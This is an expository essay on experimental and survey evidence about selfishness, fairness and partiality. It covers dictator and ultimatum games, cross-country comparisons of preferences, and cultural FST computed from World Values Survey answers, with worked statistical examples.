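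Falk and colleagues report that single questions like theirs typically have retest correlations of 0.5 to 0.6. Combining two questions should raise reliability somewhat, so 0.6 is a reasonable guess for most of the scores. It may be too high for trust, which has only one question. Falk and colleagues treat 0.33 as a very conservative estimate. The table applies the first formula to both figures.

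| Preference | Between-country share as measured | If reliability is 0.6 | If reliability is 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% | 21% | 32% |
| Altruism | 12.3% | 19% | 30% |
| Positive reciprocity | 12.0% | 19% | 29% |
| Risk-taking | 9.0% | 14% | 23% |
| Trust | 8.2% | 13% | 21% |
| Negative reciprocity | 7.0% | 11% | 19% |

Differences between countries would outweigh differences within them only if reliability fell below B/W, which is 0.16 for patience, 0.14 for altruism and 0.08 for negative reciprocity. Using the lower of the two Vietnamese correlations, 0.12, as the reliability would raise the between-country share for altruism to 54%. But that correlation comes from a single game played twice in six years, during which some people may really have become more or less generous. Real change lowers a retest correlation just as error does, but it doesn't make the differences between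 people at the time of a survey any less real. Corrections based on retests after long intervals are therefore too large.

Other errors work in the opposite direction. Retests can't detect when a respondent misunderstands a question the same way both times, because the answers look consistent. Nor can a retest within one country reveal a mistranslation that shifts everyone's answers there. These errors make the exact shares uncertain, but they would have to be very large to overturn the result. With a reliability of 0.6, between 79% and 89% of the real variation in each preference lies within countries, and even at 0.33 the figure for patience is 68%.

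## Money games: how selfish people are, within and across societies

Economists can measure generosity with real money as well as with questionnaires. In their games, people divide money with strangers, usually only once and without learning who the other person is, so they can't expect sharing to improve their reputation or earn them a favour in return. Fehr and Charness (2024) review three decades of these experiments in *Social Preferences* and report that many people give up money to help or harm others, even at stakes of up to $10,000.

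In this literature, a "selfish" player is one who cares only about how much money they take home. Someone who keeps the whole stake to buy her daughter shoes therefore counts as selfish, even though she wants the money for her daughter rather than herself.

### What each game can show

In the dictator game, one player (the dictator) receives a sum, such as $10, and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. A selfish dictator gives nothing, so any gift is evidence of some other motive.

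In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, yet responders in many societies reject very uneven ones, and proposers offer about 40% on average. Those offers are poor evidence of generosity, because a selfish proposer who expects low offers to be rejected will also make a high one. Rejections are better evidence that people care about more than their own earnings, since the responder gives up money to deny the proposer a larger amount, but the motive could be envy or anger at unfair treatment.

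In a public goods game, several players each decide how much of their own money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally. Suppose four players have $10 each and the experimenter doubles the pot. Each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to every player, so the contributor loses 50 cents. But if all four contribute everything, each goes home with $20. Contributions depend partly on what players expect of one another, and some come from confusion. *Children's Altruism in Public Good and Dictator Experiments* points out that a selfish player does best by contributing nothing, so any mistake such a player makes means giving too much, which looks like altruism.

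Selfish-looking behaviour can also come from people who care about fairness. Suppose two responders compete for an offer of 3% of the stake, and each would reject anything below 40% if alone. If each expects the other to accept, rejecting wouldn't prevent the unfair outcome and would forfeit the chance of getting the 3%, so both accept, as selfish players would.

### How much dictators give

*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled the results of more than a hundred published experiments. On average, dictators gave away about 28% of the money. About 36% of them gave nothing, 17% gave half, and 5% gave everything. Fehr and Charness put the typical average closer to 20%; Engel's collection includes many variants of the game.

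The 36% may overstate the proportion of selfish people, because in the standard game a dollar for the recipient costs the dictator a dollar, and someone who refuses at that price might still pay ten cents. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) therefore varied the price by having 176 economics students divide tokens that were worth different amounts to the two players. Giving the other person a dollar cost anything from 25 cents to four dollars. When it cost a dollar, the students gave away 23%, about as much as in earlier experiments.

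All but three students chose as if maximising a stable preference over the two payoffs, apart from tiny inconsistencies. By comparison, at least 78% of simulated people who chose at random made inconsistent choices.

About 23% of the students kept everything at every price. Another 14% always equalised the two payoffs, and 6% gave each token to whichever player it was worth more to. The remaining 57% fitted none of these patterns exactly. When Andreoni and Miller assigned everyone to the nearest pattern, 47% were selfish, 30% equalised payoffs and 22% maximised the total. So the selfish share is 23% or 47%, depending on whether students had to match the selfish pattern exactly or only be closer to it than to the other two.

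### The weight people put on a stranger's payoff

The usual way to describe these differences is a version of the earlier formula for self and others, with money in place of how well a life goes. A player ranks outcomes by

(1 − α) × own payoff + α × other's payoff, when behind

(1 − β) × own payoff + β × other's payoff, when ahead

The weight on the self, w, is 1 − α for a player who has less than the other and 1 − β for one who has more. Selfish players have α and β of zero. A player with a negative α will pay to make a richer stranger poorer. A player who has more will pay up to β/(1 − β) dollars to give the other player one dollar, so they need a β above 0.5 to give anything in the standard dictator game.

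In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018) estimated these weights, along with tendencies to repay kindness and unkindness, for 160 Swiss university students. They found three types, using a statistical model that groups similar choices without specifying in advance what the groups should be like.

| Type | Share | When ahead | When behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately altruistic | about 50% | pays 15 cents to give the other $1 | pays 7 cents to give the other $1 |
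| Strongly altruistic | 35–40% | pays 86 cents to give the other $1 | pays 19 cents to give the other $1 |
| Averse to being behind | about 10% | roughly selfish | pays 78 cents to take $1 from the other |

No purely selfish type appeared, and simulations showed that the method would have detected one. Yet the model predicts that even the average strong altruist, with a β of only 0.46, would keep the whole stake in a standard dictator game. Many of Engel's non-givers could therefore be people who are not purely selfish.

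Previous experiments had often classed about half of students as selfish. Bruhin and colleagues suspect that many of these people were moderate altruists who would give when it cost them little, which the experiments couldn't detect. In one Austrian sample of 92 students, the original classification counted 49% as selfish. By Bruhin and colleagues' definitions, about 30% of the same sample were moderately altruistic, 32% strongly altruistic and 5% averse to being behind. The share of people counted as selfish therefore depends partly on how researchers define selfishness. The weight people put on a stranger's payoff is more informative, and for half of Bruhin's students it was small.

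The students took part in two sessions, and 76% fell into the same type both times. Random assignment in the same proportions would have produced a match for about 40%. The small group averse to being behind was the least stable, with only 57% of its members in the second session having belonged to it in the first. The types also predicted behaviour in a different game, in which one player decides whether to repay another's trust. Personality, age, sex, income and similar characteristics explained 6% of the variation in trustworthiness, and adding the predictions from the three types raised this to 35%. Estimating separate weights for each student added only 2.5 percentage points.

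These weights still depend on the situation. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), whose meta-analysis Fehr and Charness summarise, averaged estimates from many experiments. In dictator games, the average α was −0.27 and the average β was 0.39. Under the formula, a player with these weights would pay 63 cents to give a poorer stranger a dollar and 21 cents to take a dollar from a richer one. In games where players respond to each other's moves, the player would pay 27 cents to give and 42 cents to take. Perhaps people see the other player more as an opponent in those games.

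### Students and everybody else

How students play money games is a poor guide to how their compatriots play them. In the Equality Equivalence Test, devised by the economist Rudolf Kerschbamer, people choose repeatedly between an equal split and an unequal one, which sometimes favours them and sometimes the other person. Fehr and Charness collected results from the test. "Inequality-averse" people pay to help a poorer stranger and also to hurt a richer one.

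| Sample | Altruistic | Inequality-averse | Envious or spiteful | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five student samples (Austria, Germany, Poland) | 28–50% | 7–12% | 2–10% | 29–58% |
| Denmark, broad sample | 47% | 23% | 9% | 20% |
| United States, broad sample | 28% | 42% | 8% | 17% |
| Germany, broad sample, 2016 | 13% | 65% | 14% | 5% |
| Germany, same panel, 2018 | 12% | 68% | 11% | 8% |

Selfish people are a minority in all the broad samples, and the German proportions hardly changed in two years. Yet the German and Danish distributions of types overlap by only about half, because Danes were much more often altruistic and Germans much more often inequality-averse. A clustering method classified a separate Danish sample of 3,691 people as 30% altruistic, 37% inequality-averse and 33% predominantly selfish.

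Unselfish players don't necessarily want the same outcome. Andreoni and Miller's equalisers would all divide a given sum in the same way whichever of the two players they were, and so, except in ties, would the students who maximised the total. Together these groups made up about 20% of the sample. An aversion to being behind is different because it concerns a person's own position. If Anna and Ben both have it and one of them must end up with more, each wants not to be the one with less. They therefore want opposite outcomes despite having the same kind of preference, as two egoists would.

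### Fifteen small-scale societies

The best-known comparison between societies began when the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2001) ran the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the stake among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, who live and work mostly in family groups, to well over half among the Lamalera, Indonesian villagers who hunt whales in large crews. Average offers by university students vary much less between industrial countries.

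Two characteristics of the societies predicted how their members played: how much people buy, sell and work for wages (market integration), and how much the local way of making a living rewards cooperation beyond the family. *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025) reports that contributions to public goods, which Henrich's team measured in seven small-scale societies, followed the same two characteristics. This doesn't fit the idea that trade makes people selfish. But ultimatum offers mix generosity with fear of rejection, so we know less about differences in selfishness than the range from a quarter to over half suggests. Members of a society with high offers might care more about strangers, or they might think strangers are more likely to reject a low offer.

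Henrich and colleagues attributed the differences to the societies' institutions and culture. Lamba and Mace (2011), in *Demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation across human populations*, objected that such studies mostly sample one population per society, so they can't separate the effects of a society's culture from those of local circumstances. They found large differences between villages of a single people, the Pahari Korwa of central India.

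For example, suppose that individual generosity has a variance of 80 within villages, that village averages within a society have a variance of 15, and that society averages have a variance of 5. Researchers who visit one village in each society will find a variance of 20 between their samples and attribute 20% of all variation to society, when the correct figure is 5%. If they visit four villages per society, the variance between the societies' averages falls to 5 + 15/4, or 8.75. Researchers can separate differences between societies from differences between villages only if they measure several villages in each society.

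Other studies have also found large local differences. Nettle, Colléony and Cockerill (2011), in *Variation in Cooperative Behaviour within a Single City*, ran dictator games with randomly selected residents of two neighbourhoods in Newcastle upon Tyne. On average, residents of the affluent neighbourhood gave away close to half the stake, and residents of the deprived one close to a tenth. The gap is at least as wide as the one between the Machiguenga and the Lamalera, though the games differ and Nettle and colleagues deliberately chose one very affluent and one very deprived neighbourhood. Smith, Dyble and colleagues, in *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter-gatherer cooperation*, found that cooperation varied greatly between camps of the Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines. *Cooperation is related to dispersal patterns in Sino-Tibetan populations* uses three games played by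 720 people in 36 villages, and links cooperation to how commonly women move away from their home community.

The local studies undermine the practice of using one village's average to represent the generosity of a whole people, but they don't show that culture is unimportant. Henrich and colleagues replied to Lamba and Mace in 2012 that culture accounts for variation in how people play. A village can have its own customs, and poverty or a shifting population may change behaviour by changing what neighbours expect of one another.

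### Comparing whole countries

National samples avoid this problem because they draw people from many communities. Andre and colleagues had more than 50,000 people play a game, using a nationally representative sample in each of 125 countries. Each participant was paired with a stranger from the same country and decided whether to give up money to cooperate. If both cooperated, the researchers donated to a climate charity. Worldwide, 69% of people cooperated, but national rates ranged from 28% to 92%.

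Most of the variation is still within countries, despite this wide range. If national rates are roughly normally distributed, a range of 64 percentage points among 125 countries implies a standard deviation of about 12 points. In that case, around 7% of the variance in people's choices is between countries. A yes-or-no choice also doesn't show how willing someone is to cooperate. If willingness is normally distributed and people cooperate when theirs passes some threshold, about 13% of the variance in willingness is between countries. That is close to the 12.3% for altruism as measured by the Global Preference Survey.

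Selfishness explains only part of that variation. The charity gets money only if both players cooperate, so a generous person who expects the partner to refuse has little reason to pay. Andre and colleagues found that people cooperate more in countries where people expect more cooperation. Some people may also care about strangers but not about the climate.

By contrast, Spadaro and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 1,500 studies of cooperation, going back to 1958, and found no significant differences between societies after adjusting for how the experiments were run. Cultural factors also didn't predict which societies cooperated more. Andre and colleagues point out that 85% of these studies used non-representative student samples, 80% were of Western populations, and the experiments differed in group size, payment, and whether players could talk to or punish one another. Adjusting for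 so many differences leaves a lot of noise, which could easily hide moderate differences between countries.

The reliance on students can't be the whole explanation, because Herrmann and colleagues (2008) found substantial differences among undergraduates in 15 countries who played comparable public goods games. In some countries, players often paid to punish the people who had contributed most. So the meta-analysis's null finding is probably due more to its mixture of experiments than to real uniformity. But it's still a good reason not to assume that a striking contrast between two places is typical.

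### Do games measure preferences or local norms?

Players' choices might reflect what people around them regard as proper, rather than how much they care about how much money others get, as all these comparisons assume. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, two of Henrich's fifteen societies, proposers often offered more than half the stake and responders often rejected these offers. This is hard to explain if players care only about money or equality. The usual explanation is that accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to the giver.

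Dictators elsewhere respond to cues as well. Charness and Gneezy found that revealing family names raised the average gift from 18% to 27%. Dictators keep more when they have earned the money or won their role in a quiz. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reanalysed Engel's data and found that dictators also give significantly less when they can also take money from the recipient. Someone who prefers giving $2 to giving nothing should still prefer it when taking becomes possible. A likely explanation is that people feel they are supposed to give when their only choices are to give or not.

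Anonymous games also match everyday behaviour poorly in some places. According to Smith and colleagues, earlier research had found little correspondence between dictator or ultimatum games and real cooperation in small-scale societies, but some in large industrial ones. Their own games, in which Agta players knew who would get the resources, did correspond to actual sharing. Among hunter-gatherers who rarely deal with strangers, anonymous games may mostly measure how players interpret an odd situation.

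The best reply to the norms objection comes from experiments that separately estimate what a person considers fair and how much they will pay for it. Cappelen and colleagues (2007) first let players invest money, which was randomly multiplied by 4 or 2. Each player then decided, as dictator, how to split a pair's combined proceeds. Suppose Anna invests 100 at the high rate and Ben invests 50 at the low one, so she produces 400 and he produces 100. A strict egalitarian thinks Anna should get half of the 500. A liberal egalitarian ignores the luck of the rates and divides the money in proportion to investment, which gives her two thirds. A libertarian thinks she should keep the 400 she produced.

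Cappelen and colleagues assume that a dictator maximises

y − γ(y − F)²/2X

where y is what the dictator keeps, F is the amount that he or she considers fair, X is the pot, and γ is the weight on fairness. The best choice is then y = F + X/γ, which is the fair amount plus a fraction 1/γ of the pot. If Anna is the dictator and her γ is 5, she keeps an extra 100 whatever her ideal.

| Anna's ideal | Fair amount for Anna | What she keeps | What she gives Ben |
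|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 250 | 350 | 150 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 333 | 433 | 67 |
| Libertarian | 400 | 500 | 0 |

The libertarian Anna looks completely selfish, although she weighs fairness as heavily as the other two. Comparing different pairs makes it possible to separate selfishness from the choice of fairness ideal. When both partners have invested the same amount at the same rate, all three ideals recommend an equal split, so anything the dictator keeps beyond half reveals γ. The dictator's choices in unequal pairs then show which ideal he or she holds. Cappelen and colleagues estimated that 44% of their participants were strict egalitarians, 38% liberal egalitarians and 18% libertarians. In a later study of Norwegian and German students, the proportions were 23%, 43% and 35%, respectively.

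This method relies on a list of three ideals that the researchers drew up in advance, and Fehr and Charness would like to see experiments that infer each person's ideal from the data. γ also doesn't show why someone pays for fairness. A dictator might care about the recipient, or might only want to do what her upbringing taught her was right. But the distinction between a person's ideal and the weight she puts on fairness matters when comparing societies, because Fehr and Charness report large cultural differences in whether people think luck justifies inequality. Two populations could put the same weight on fairness and still give away very different amounts.

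## Partiality: preferring one's own family, group and country

In most money games, players weigh their own payoff against a stranger's. Many choices outside the laboratory are instead between other people, some of whom are closer to the person choosing. A manager can hire her nephew or a better applicant, and a voter can support spending tax money at home or abroad. Partiality in such choices is different from selfishness, since a father who goes hungry to feed his daughter might not skip a meal to feed someone else's child.

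The philosopher C. D. Broad (1971) called desires of this kind other-regarding but self-referential. In *Self and others*, he argued that common-sense morality is usually like this too, because it recognises special obligations to people such as one's family and compatriots.

Partiality also changes who is opposed to whom. Selfish people compete with everyone, including their neighbours. But two Norwegians who each want "that my country wins" want the same outcome, and both oppose a Swede who wants "that my country wins". In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant mocks the supposed harmony between such rivals with a remark attributed to Francis I of France about the Emperor Charles V, when both men wanted Milan: "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also". If each ruler's subjects are partial to their own side, the two populations are opposed as well.

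### Dividing $1,000 between a friend and a stranger

Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, measured partiality separately from selfishness. Respondents imagined that they had earned $1,000 and had to divide all of it between two people with the same standard of living. One was a random stranger from the respondent's country. The other was a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or someone of the same religion or ethnic background. Each respondent faced two of these five pairings, chosen at random, and then divided another $1,000 between a stranger from their own country and a stranger from anywhere in the world. Gallup surveyed 63,788 people in 60 countries, mostly by telephone, between September 2020 and February 2021. The samples were nationally representative, and the amounts were in local currency and scaled to national income.

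Suppose a respondent gives weight g to the closer person's welfare and weight s to the stranger's, and that each extra dollar matters less the more someone already has (specifically, that welfare rises with the logarithm of the money). The respondent's best choice is then to give the closer person

g / (g + s)

of the money. Someone who cares three times as much about a friend as about a stranger gives the friend 75%. Doubling both weights changes nothing, so the answers show how people weigh others against one another but not how much they care about others overall. On average, respondents gave about 63% to the closer person, which implies that they weighed that person's welfare about 1.7 times as heavily as the stranger's. The ratio depends on the logarithm. If the value of extra money falls faster, in proportion to the square of what someone has, the same split implies a ratio of about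 3.

About 26% of respondents divided the money equally every time. Another 60% favoured the closer person on average without giving them everything, and 6% always gave them everything. Family came first in 55 of the 60 countries, and friends came second in 42. People gave a family member 22% more than someone who only shared their religion. They also favoured a compatriot over a foreigner quite strongly, even though both were strangers.

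Cappelen and colleagues asked half of the respondents, chosen at random, to do what they thought was morally right. This lowered the average share they gave the closer person by only 0.6 percentage points. Most people who favour their own therefore seem to think it is morally right to do so. (Broad warned that historical causes could make such restricted altruism seem right to most people even if it were not.) Telling respondents that both recipients were equally good people made no significant difference, which suggests that they weren't simply assuming their own group deserved more.

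Some respondents probably mixed up the recipients. In 11% of decisions, the closer person got less than half. Among people who answered this way, those who gave strangers the most were the least likely to report having helped a stranger in the past month. Among everyone else, those who gave strangers the most were the most likely to report it. Cappelen and colleagues concluded that many of these answers were the opposite of what respondents intended, and reversed them for the 6.8% of respondents who consistently gave the closer person less. Almost every analysis produces similar results with the original data.

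### What predicts partiality

Country explains 8.4% of the variation in how people divided the money. By the same calculation as before, two typical countries differ by a d of 0.34 and their distributions overlap by 86%, much like the countries in the value surveys. If the answers have a reliability of 0.6, country's share is 13% after correcting for measurement error. The countries at the extremes are again much further apart than a typical pair. The more distant person received about 26% of the money in China, India and Israel, and 46% in Ethiopia.

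Personal characteristics predict rather little of how partial someone is. An 80-year-old gives the more distant person about 4.7 percentage points less than a 20-year-old in the same country. Men give about 2 points less than women, and religious people about 1 point less than others. Graduates are less partial than their compatriots in rich Western countries but more partial in low- and middle-income countries, and the pattern is similar for people who live in big cities. Researchers who studied only Europe and North America could easily have concluded that education makes people less partial everywhere.

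Partiality is stronger in countries where people's ancestors lived in tight extended families, where cousins marry more often, and where farming long depended on irrigation. It is weaker in countries that are more Christian or more democratic. These correlations range from 0.38 to 0.55 in size after adjustment for income per head. They fit the theory that people become partial where their livelihood depends on cooperating with relatives and neighbours, but they don't establish causes. Richer countries are, if anything, slightly more partial than poorer ones, contrary to a common view in cultural psychology.

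Cappelen and colleagues found that, within countries, age groups that had spent more of their lives under democratic government were less partial. Among migrants living in the same country, those from more democratic countries were also less partial. However, the results on exposure to democracy are not significant without the correction for reversed answers.

### Favouring compatriots in 42 nations

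People may also favour compatriots when being generous costs them money. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) had 18,411 people play a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by being selfish but both do better if neither is. Both players had 10 units, each worth two and a half minutes' average pay, and could give any number of them to the other, who received double. Each player ended up with 10 units if both kept everything and 20 if both gave everything. Participants made twelve such decisions with different partners. Four partners were from the participant's own country, four were from other named countries, and four were of undisclosed nationality.

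Participants gave more to compatriots than to others in all 42 nations, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The average difference was modest (d = 0.22), so the distributions of amounts given to compatriots and to others overlapped by about 91%. The d was only 0.05 or 0.06 in Peru, Nigeria and Hong Kong, and was highest in Venezuela (0.44) and Canada (0.40).

Part of this bias may reflect trust rather than preference. Participants expected compatriots to give more, and this expectation was associated with favouring them. Reputation is a less likely explanation, because the bias was about the same whether or not participants believed their choices would appear online under a nickname. Romano and colleagues also compared foreign partners with those of unknown nationality, and concluded that participants were favouring compatriots rather than penalising foreigners. They caution,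 however, that the game isn't ideal for detecting a wish to harm outsiders.

Most participants played for imaginary money. Romano and colleagues randomly assigned some people in Brazil, India and Poland to play for real money, but this changed neither how much they gave nor how much they favoured compatriots.

The nations hardly differed in the strength of the bias. Its standard deviation was 1.25 within nations and 0.13 between them, so only about 1% of the variance was between nations. Two typical nations would differ by a d of 0.12, and their distributions would overlap by 95%. Even if two thirds of the variation within nations were random error, the between-nation share would be only about 3%. The rule of law, religiosity, kinship norms and the prevalence of disease did not predict which nations were more biased. Culturally close nations were no more alike in their bias than distant ones.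 The nations did differ in how much their members gave to partners in general.

Differences between the tasks may partly explain why Cappelen and colleagues found so much more variation between countries than Romano and colleagues did. In Cappelen's task, people must give away a fixed sum, so every extra dollar for a compatriot is a dollar less for someone else. In the prisoner's dilemma, players can be generous to everyone or to no one, so selfishness can hide partiality: a player who keeps everything shows no bias even if he cares far more about compatriots than about foreigners. Half of Cappelen's overall score also concerns relatives, friends, neighbours and other groups within a country, and the importance of family may vary more from place to place than the importance of nationality. Romano and colleagues also recruited from online panels, which probably underrepresent poor and rural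 people in countries such as Kenya and Pakistan.

### Two countries and one river

Suppose two countries, Northland and Southland, share a river that can't meet the needs of both. A polling company asks people in each country what percentage of the water their own country should get. In both countries, 25% of people answer 50%, 65% answer 70%, and 10% answer 100%. The average is 68% in both countries, so the survey shows no difference between the two populations. Yet three quarters of each population want their own country to get more than half of the same water.

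The disagreement appears when the pollsters record what percentage each person wants *Northland* to get. The Northlanders' answers stay the same. A Southlander who wants 70% for Southland wants 30% for Northland, so the Southern average becomes 32%.

| | "My country's share" | "Northland's share" |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer in Northland | 68% | 68% |
| Average answer in Southland | 68% | 32% |
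| Standardised difference (d) | 0 | 2.6 |
| Between-group share of variance | 0% | 64% |
| Overlap | 100% | 25% |

Both columns describe the same preferences. The first measures whether people's preferences have the same form, and the second whether they favor the same outcome. The remaining 25% overlap consists entirely of people who want to divide the water equally.

More generally, let p be the average percentage that Northlanders want for Northland, and q the average percentage that Southlanders want for Southland. The survey measures

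p − q

while the gap between the outcomes that the two sides want is

p + q − 100

Two equally partial populations always give the same average survey answer, even though the outcomes they want are further apart the more partial they are. Conversely, if Northlanders want 70% of the water for themselves and Southlanders want only 30% for themselves, their survey answers differ by 40 points even though they agree on how the water should be divided.

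The same calculation can be done with real figures from Cappelen's survey, in which people in the average country gave 37.5% of the money to the stranger from anywhere in the world and 62.5% to the compatriot. If people in two such countries had to divide $1,000 between one citizen of each, each population would on average want its own citizen to get $625 and the other to get $375, so they would disagree by $250 over how much each citizen should get. This assumes they would treat someone from the other country like any other foreigner. They might be less generous if the two countries were already in a dispute.

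A between-group share near zero therefore doesn't show that groups agree about outcomes when the question is about "my" family, group or country. For example, Romano's between-nation share is 1% because people nearly everywhere favour their own nation. A low share is better evidence that groups agree when the question is impersonal.

Some questions are indexical without containing the word "my". Cappelen's respondents also rated their agreement with the statement that their national government should focus on helping the poor in their own country rather than the poor elsewhere. A Kenyan and a Norwegian who both strongly agree give the same answer, but the Kenyan wants Kenya's government to put poor Kenyans first and the Norwegian wants Norway's government to put poor Norwegians first. These wishes conflict only if both governments are deciding how to spend a shared fund.

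### People who favour nobody

Impartial people are the exception, because a Northlander and a Southlander who both want an equal split want the same outcome. If the 26% of Cappelen's respondents who always divided the money equally are impartial, nationality alone would not lead about a quarter of humanity to take sides in such a dispute.

There are reasons to think that 26% is too high. Dividing money equally is the easiest answer to give, especially over the telephone, and costs the respondent nothing. Each person also made only three decisions. With two pairings drawn at random from five, 60% of respondents never had to choose between a relative and a stranger, which is where partiality is strongest. And people who divide gifts equally don't necessarily want their government to do so. Even among the least partial respondents, the average answer to the statement about helping the poor lay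 between "strongly agree" and "somewhat agree". (They may have thought that every government should look after its own poor, which is an impersonal view.)

How people divide the money is weakly related to their behaviour. Those who divide it equally are about 6 percentage points more likely to have helped a stranger in the past month than people in the same country who give everything to the closer person.

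Kranton, Pease and colleagues (2018), in *Groupy and Not Groupy Behavior*, found a similar proportion of impartial people in a different kind of experiment. Participants from a university subject pool divided income once in groups formed for the experiment and once in political groups. On average, they cared more about equality with members of their own group than with outsiders, but 34% treated insiders and outsiders alike. In an earlier version, *Groupy and Non-Groupy Behavior* (2016), Kranton and colleagues report that 20% reduced the total income when paired with an outsider, even at a cost to themselves.

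Many participants were biased in both settings, and others in neither. Kranton and colleagues infer that bias depends on whether people are divided into groups, rather than on what the groups stand for. *Groupy vs. NonGroupy Social Preferences* (2016) also suggests that individual tendencies may explain bias better than the history of a particular division. If that is true outside universities, settling one dispute between groups won't make their members impartial, and many may take sides just as readily in the next.

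## The World Values Survey and the case that group differences matter

Most of the comparisons so far looked at one trait at a time, and country rarely explained much more than a tenth of the measured variation. The best argument that group differences matter relies on combining many traits. Two countries can overlap by 85% on each of a hundred questions, yet someone's full set of answers may still reveal which of the two they come from. Researchers who make this argument often use the World Values Survey, because its interviewers ask people in dozens of countries about many topics, including religion, politics, family and work.

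### Cultural FST

Geneticists measure how far populations have diverged with the fixation index, or FST. Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope*, calculated the same index from World Values Survey answers, treating each question as a gene and each possible answer as a variant of that gene. For a single question,

FST = (T − S) / T

where T is the chance that two random people from the combined population give different answers, and S is the same chance for two people from one country. Suppose two thirds of people in one country and one third in another, equally large, answer yes to some question. Two compatriots then disagree 44.4% of the time and two random people from the combined population 50% of the time, so the FST is (0.500 − 0.444) / 0.500, or 0.11. For a yes-or-no question, this is simply the between-group share of the variance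 when there are only two groups.

Bell and colleagues asked whether natural selection could favour some large groups over others, which requires the groups to differ. Between neighbouring countries, they found an average cultural FST of about 0.08, compared with about 0.005 for genes. They say there are good reasons to think the cultural figures are too low, in a passage quoted in Cognition and Culture's *The cultural group selection hypothesis*. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* also reports that cultural FST values between ethnolinguistic groups are about ten times the relevant genetic ones.

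Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, extended the method to 170,247 people in 80 countries who answered the survey between 2005 and 2014. They averaged the FST over all questions about values, beliefs and behaviour that people could plausibly learn from one another. One advantage of this index over national averages is that it takes account of how people's answers are spread. For instance, Brazil and Turkey score almost the same (38 and 37) on the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's index of individualism, but Brazilians differ more among themselves in their beliefs and values.

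The table gives the distances between some pairs of countries. To make these distances easier to picture, the last two columns show how many percentage points apart the countries would be on a yes-or-no question that divides their combined population evenly.

| Pair | Cultural FST | Equivalent gap | Equivalent gap if the published FST is doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 0.026 | 16 points | 11 points |
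| China and Vietnam | 0.057 | 24 points | 17 points |
| United States and India | 0.093 | 30 points | 22 points |
| United States and Japan | 0.115 | 34 points | 24 points |
| United States and China | 0.150 | 39 points | 27 points |
| United States and Egypt | 0.234 | 48 points | 34 points |
| Sweden and Colombia | 0.261 | 51 points | 36 points |

The last column is there because the paper is inconsistent. One of Muthukrishna and colleagues' formulas divides the variance between groups by the number of groups minus one, which doubles the result for two countries. Two countries in total disagreement would then score 2, although the paper gives 1 as the maximum. If the published distances come from this formula, the smaller gaps are correct.

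Either way, the distances are broadly in line with the other surveys. The average distance from the United States is 0.11. If other countries are about as far from one another as they are from the United States, that would correspond to a between-country share of about 20% by the first formula and 11% by the second. Muthukrishna and colleagues note that none of the distances from the United States or China reaches 0.3, and that people in different cultures have more in common than not. They add that small differences can still be important, such as the genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees.

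Muthukrishna and colleagues' method probably understates the differences between countries. To keep a national preference for extreme answers from looking like a difference in values, the researchers merged "very important" with "rather important", and "not very important" with "not at all important". But this also discards real differences in strength, so two countries that both lean liberal look alike even if one leans much further.

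The distances also don't depend much on which questions the researchers included. When they discarded a random half of the questions, the new distances from the United States correlated at 0.95 with the original ones, and those from China at 0.87.

Cultural distance also predicts some behaviour outside surveys. People in countries culturally further from the United States donate less blood (a correlation of −0.50) and return fewer lost wallets with money in them (−0.49), and their diplomats got more unpaid parking tickets in New York while immunity protected them from penalties (0.40). Cultural distance from China predicts these behaviours less well. But the correlations don't show that values cause the behaviour, because countries culturally closer to the United States also tend to be less corrupt.

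### A hundred small differences

Geneticists had a similar dispute about small between-group shares. In 1972 Richard Lewontin analysed 17 genes and found that about 85% of human genetic variation lies within populations, 8% between populations of the same race, and 6% between races. He concluded that racial classification had virtually no genetic significance. In 2003 the statistician A. W. F. Edwards replied that the percentages were right but the conclusion didn't follow, because Lewontin had considered each gene separately. Small differences in the frequencies of many genes, taken together, are a good guide to where someone's ancestors lived, even though any one gene is not.

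The same can be true of values. Suppose two countries differ by a d of 0.38 (0.376 before rounding) on each of k traits, which is typical when 10% of the variance is between countries. Someone who wants to guess which country a person comes from can add up the person's scores, counting each trait in the direction in which the first country is higher, and pick the country whose average total is closer. If the traits are uncorrelated within countries, adding traits moves the average totals apart in proportion to k, but the standard deviation of the totals grows only in proportion to √k, because each person's highs and lows partly cancel out. The countries' distance on the total is therefore

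D = d × √k

and if the countries are equally large and the scores normal, the guess is right with probability Φ(D/2). With one trait it is right 57% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. With ten traits it is right about 72% of the time, and with a hundred about 97%.

Correlated traits add much less. If every pair of traits has a correlation of r within countries, and one country is higher on all of them, the distance becomes

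D = d × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

| Number of traits | Correct guesses if r = 0 | If r = 0.1 | If r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| 10 | 72% | 67% | 62% |
| 100 | 97% | 72% | 63% |

Answers about religion, sex and the family tend to be correlated, so a hundred survey questions provide far fewer than a hundred independent pieces of information. With a correlation of just 0.1 between traits, even a million traits would be no more informative than ten uncorrelated ones.

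Correlation can also make countries easier to distinguish. Suppose that in both countries people who pray more also tend to give more to charity, but that people in the first country, on average, pray more and give less than people in the second. Someone who prays a lot and gives little is then unusual in both countries but much more likely to come from the first. How accurately we can guess someone's country therefore depends on both the size of the national differences and whether they follow the same pattern as the differences among compatriots.

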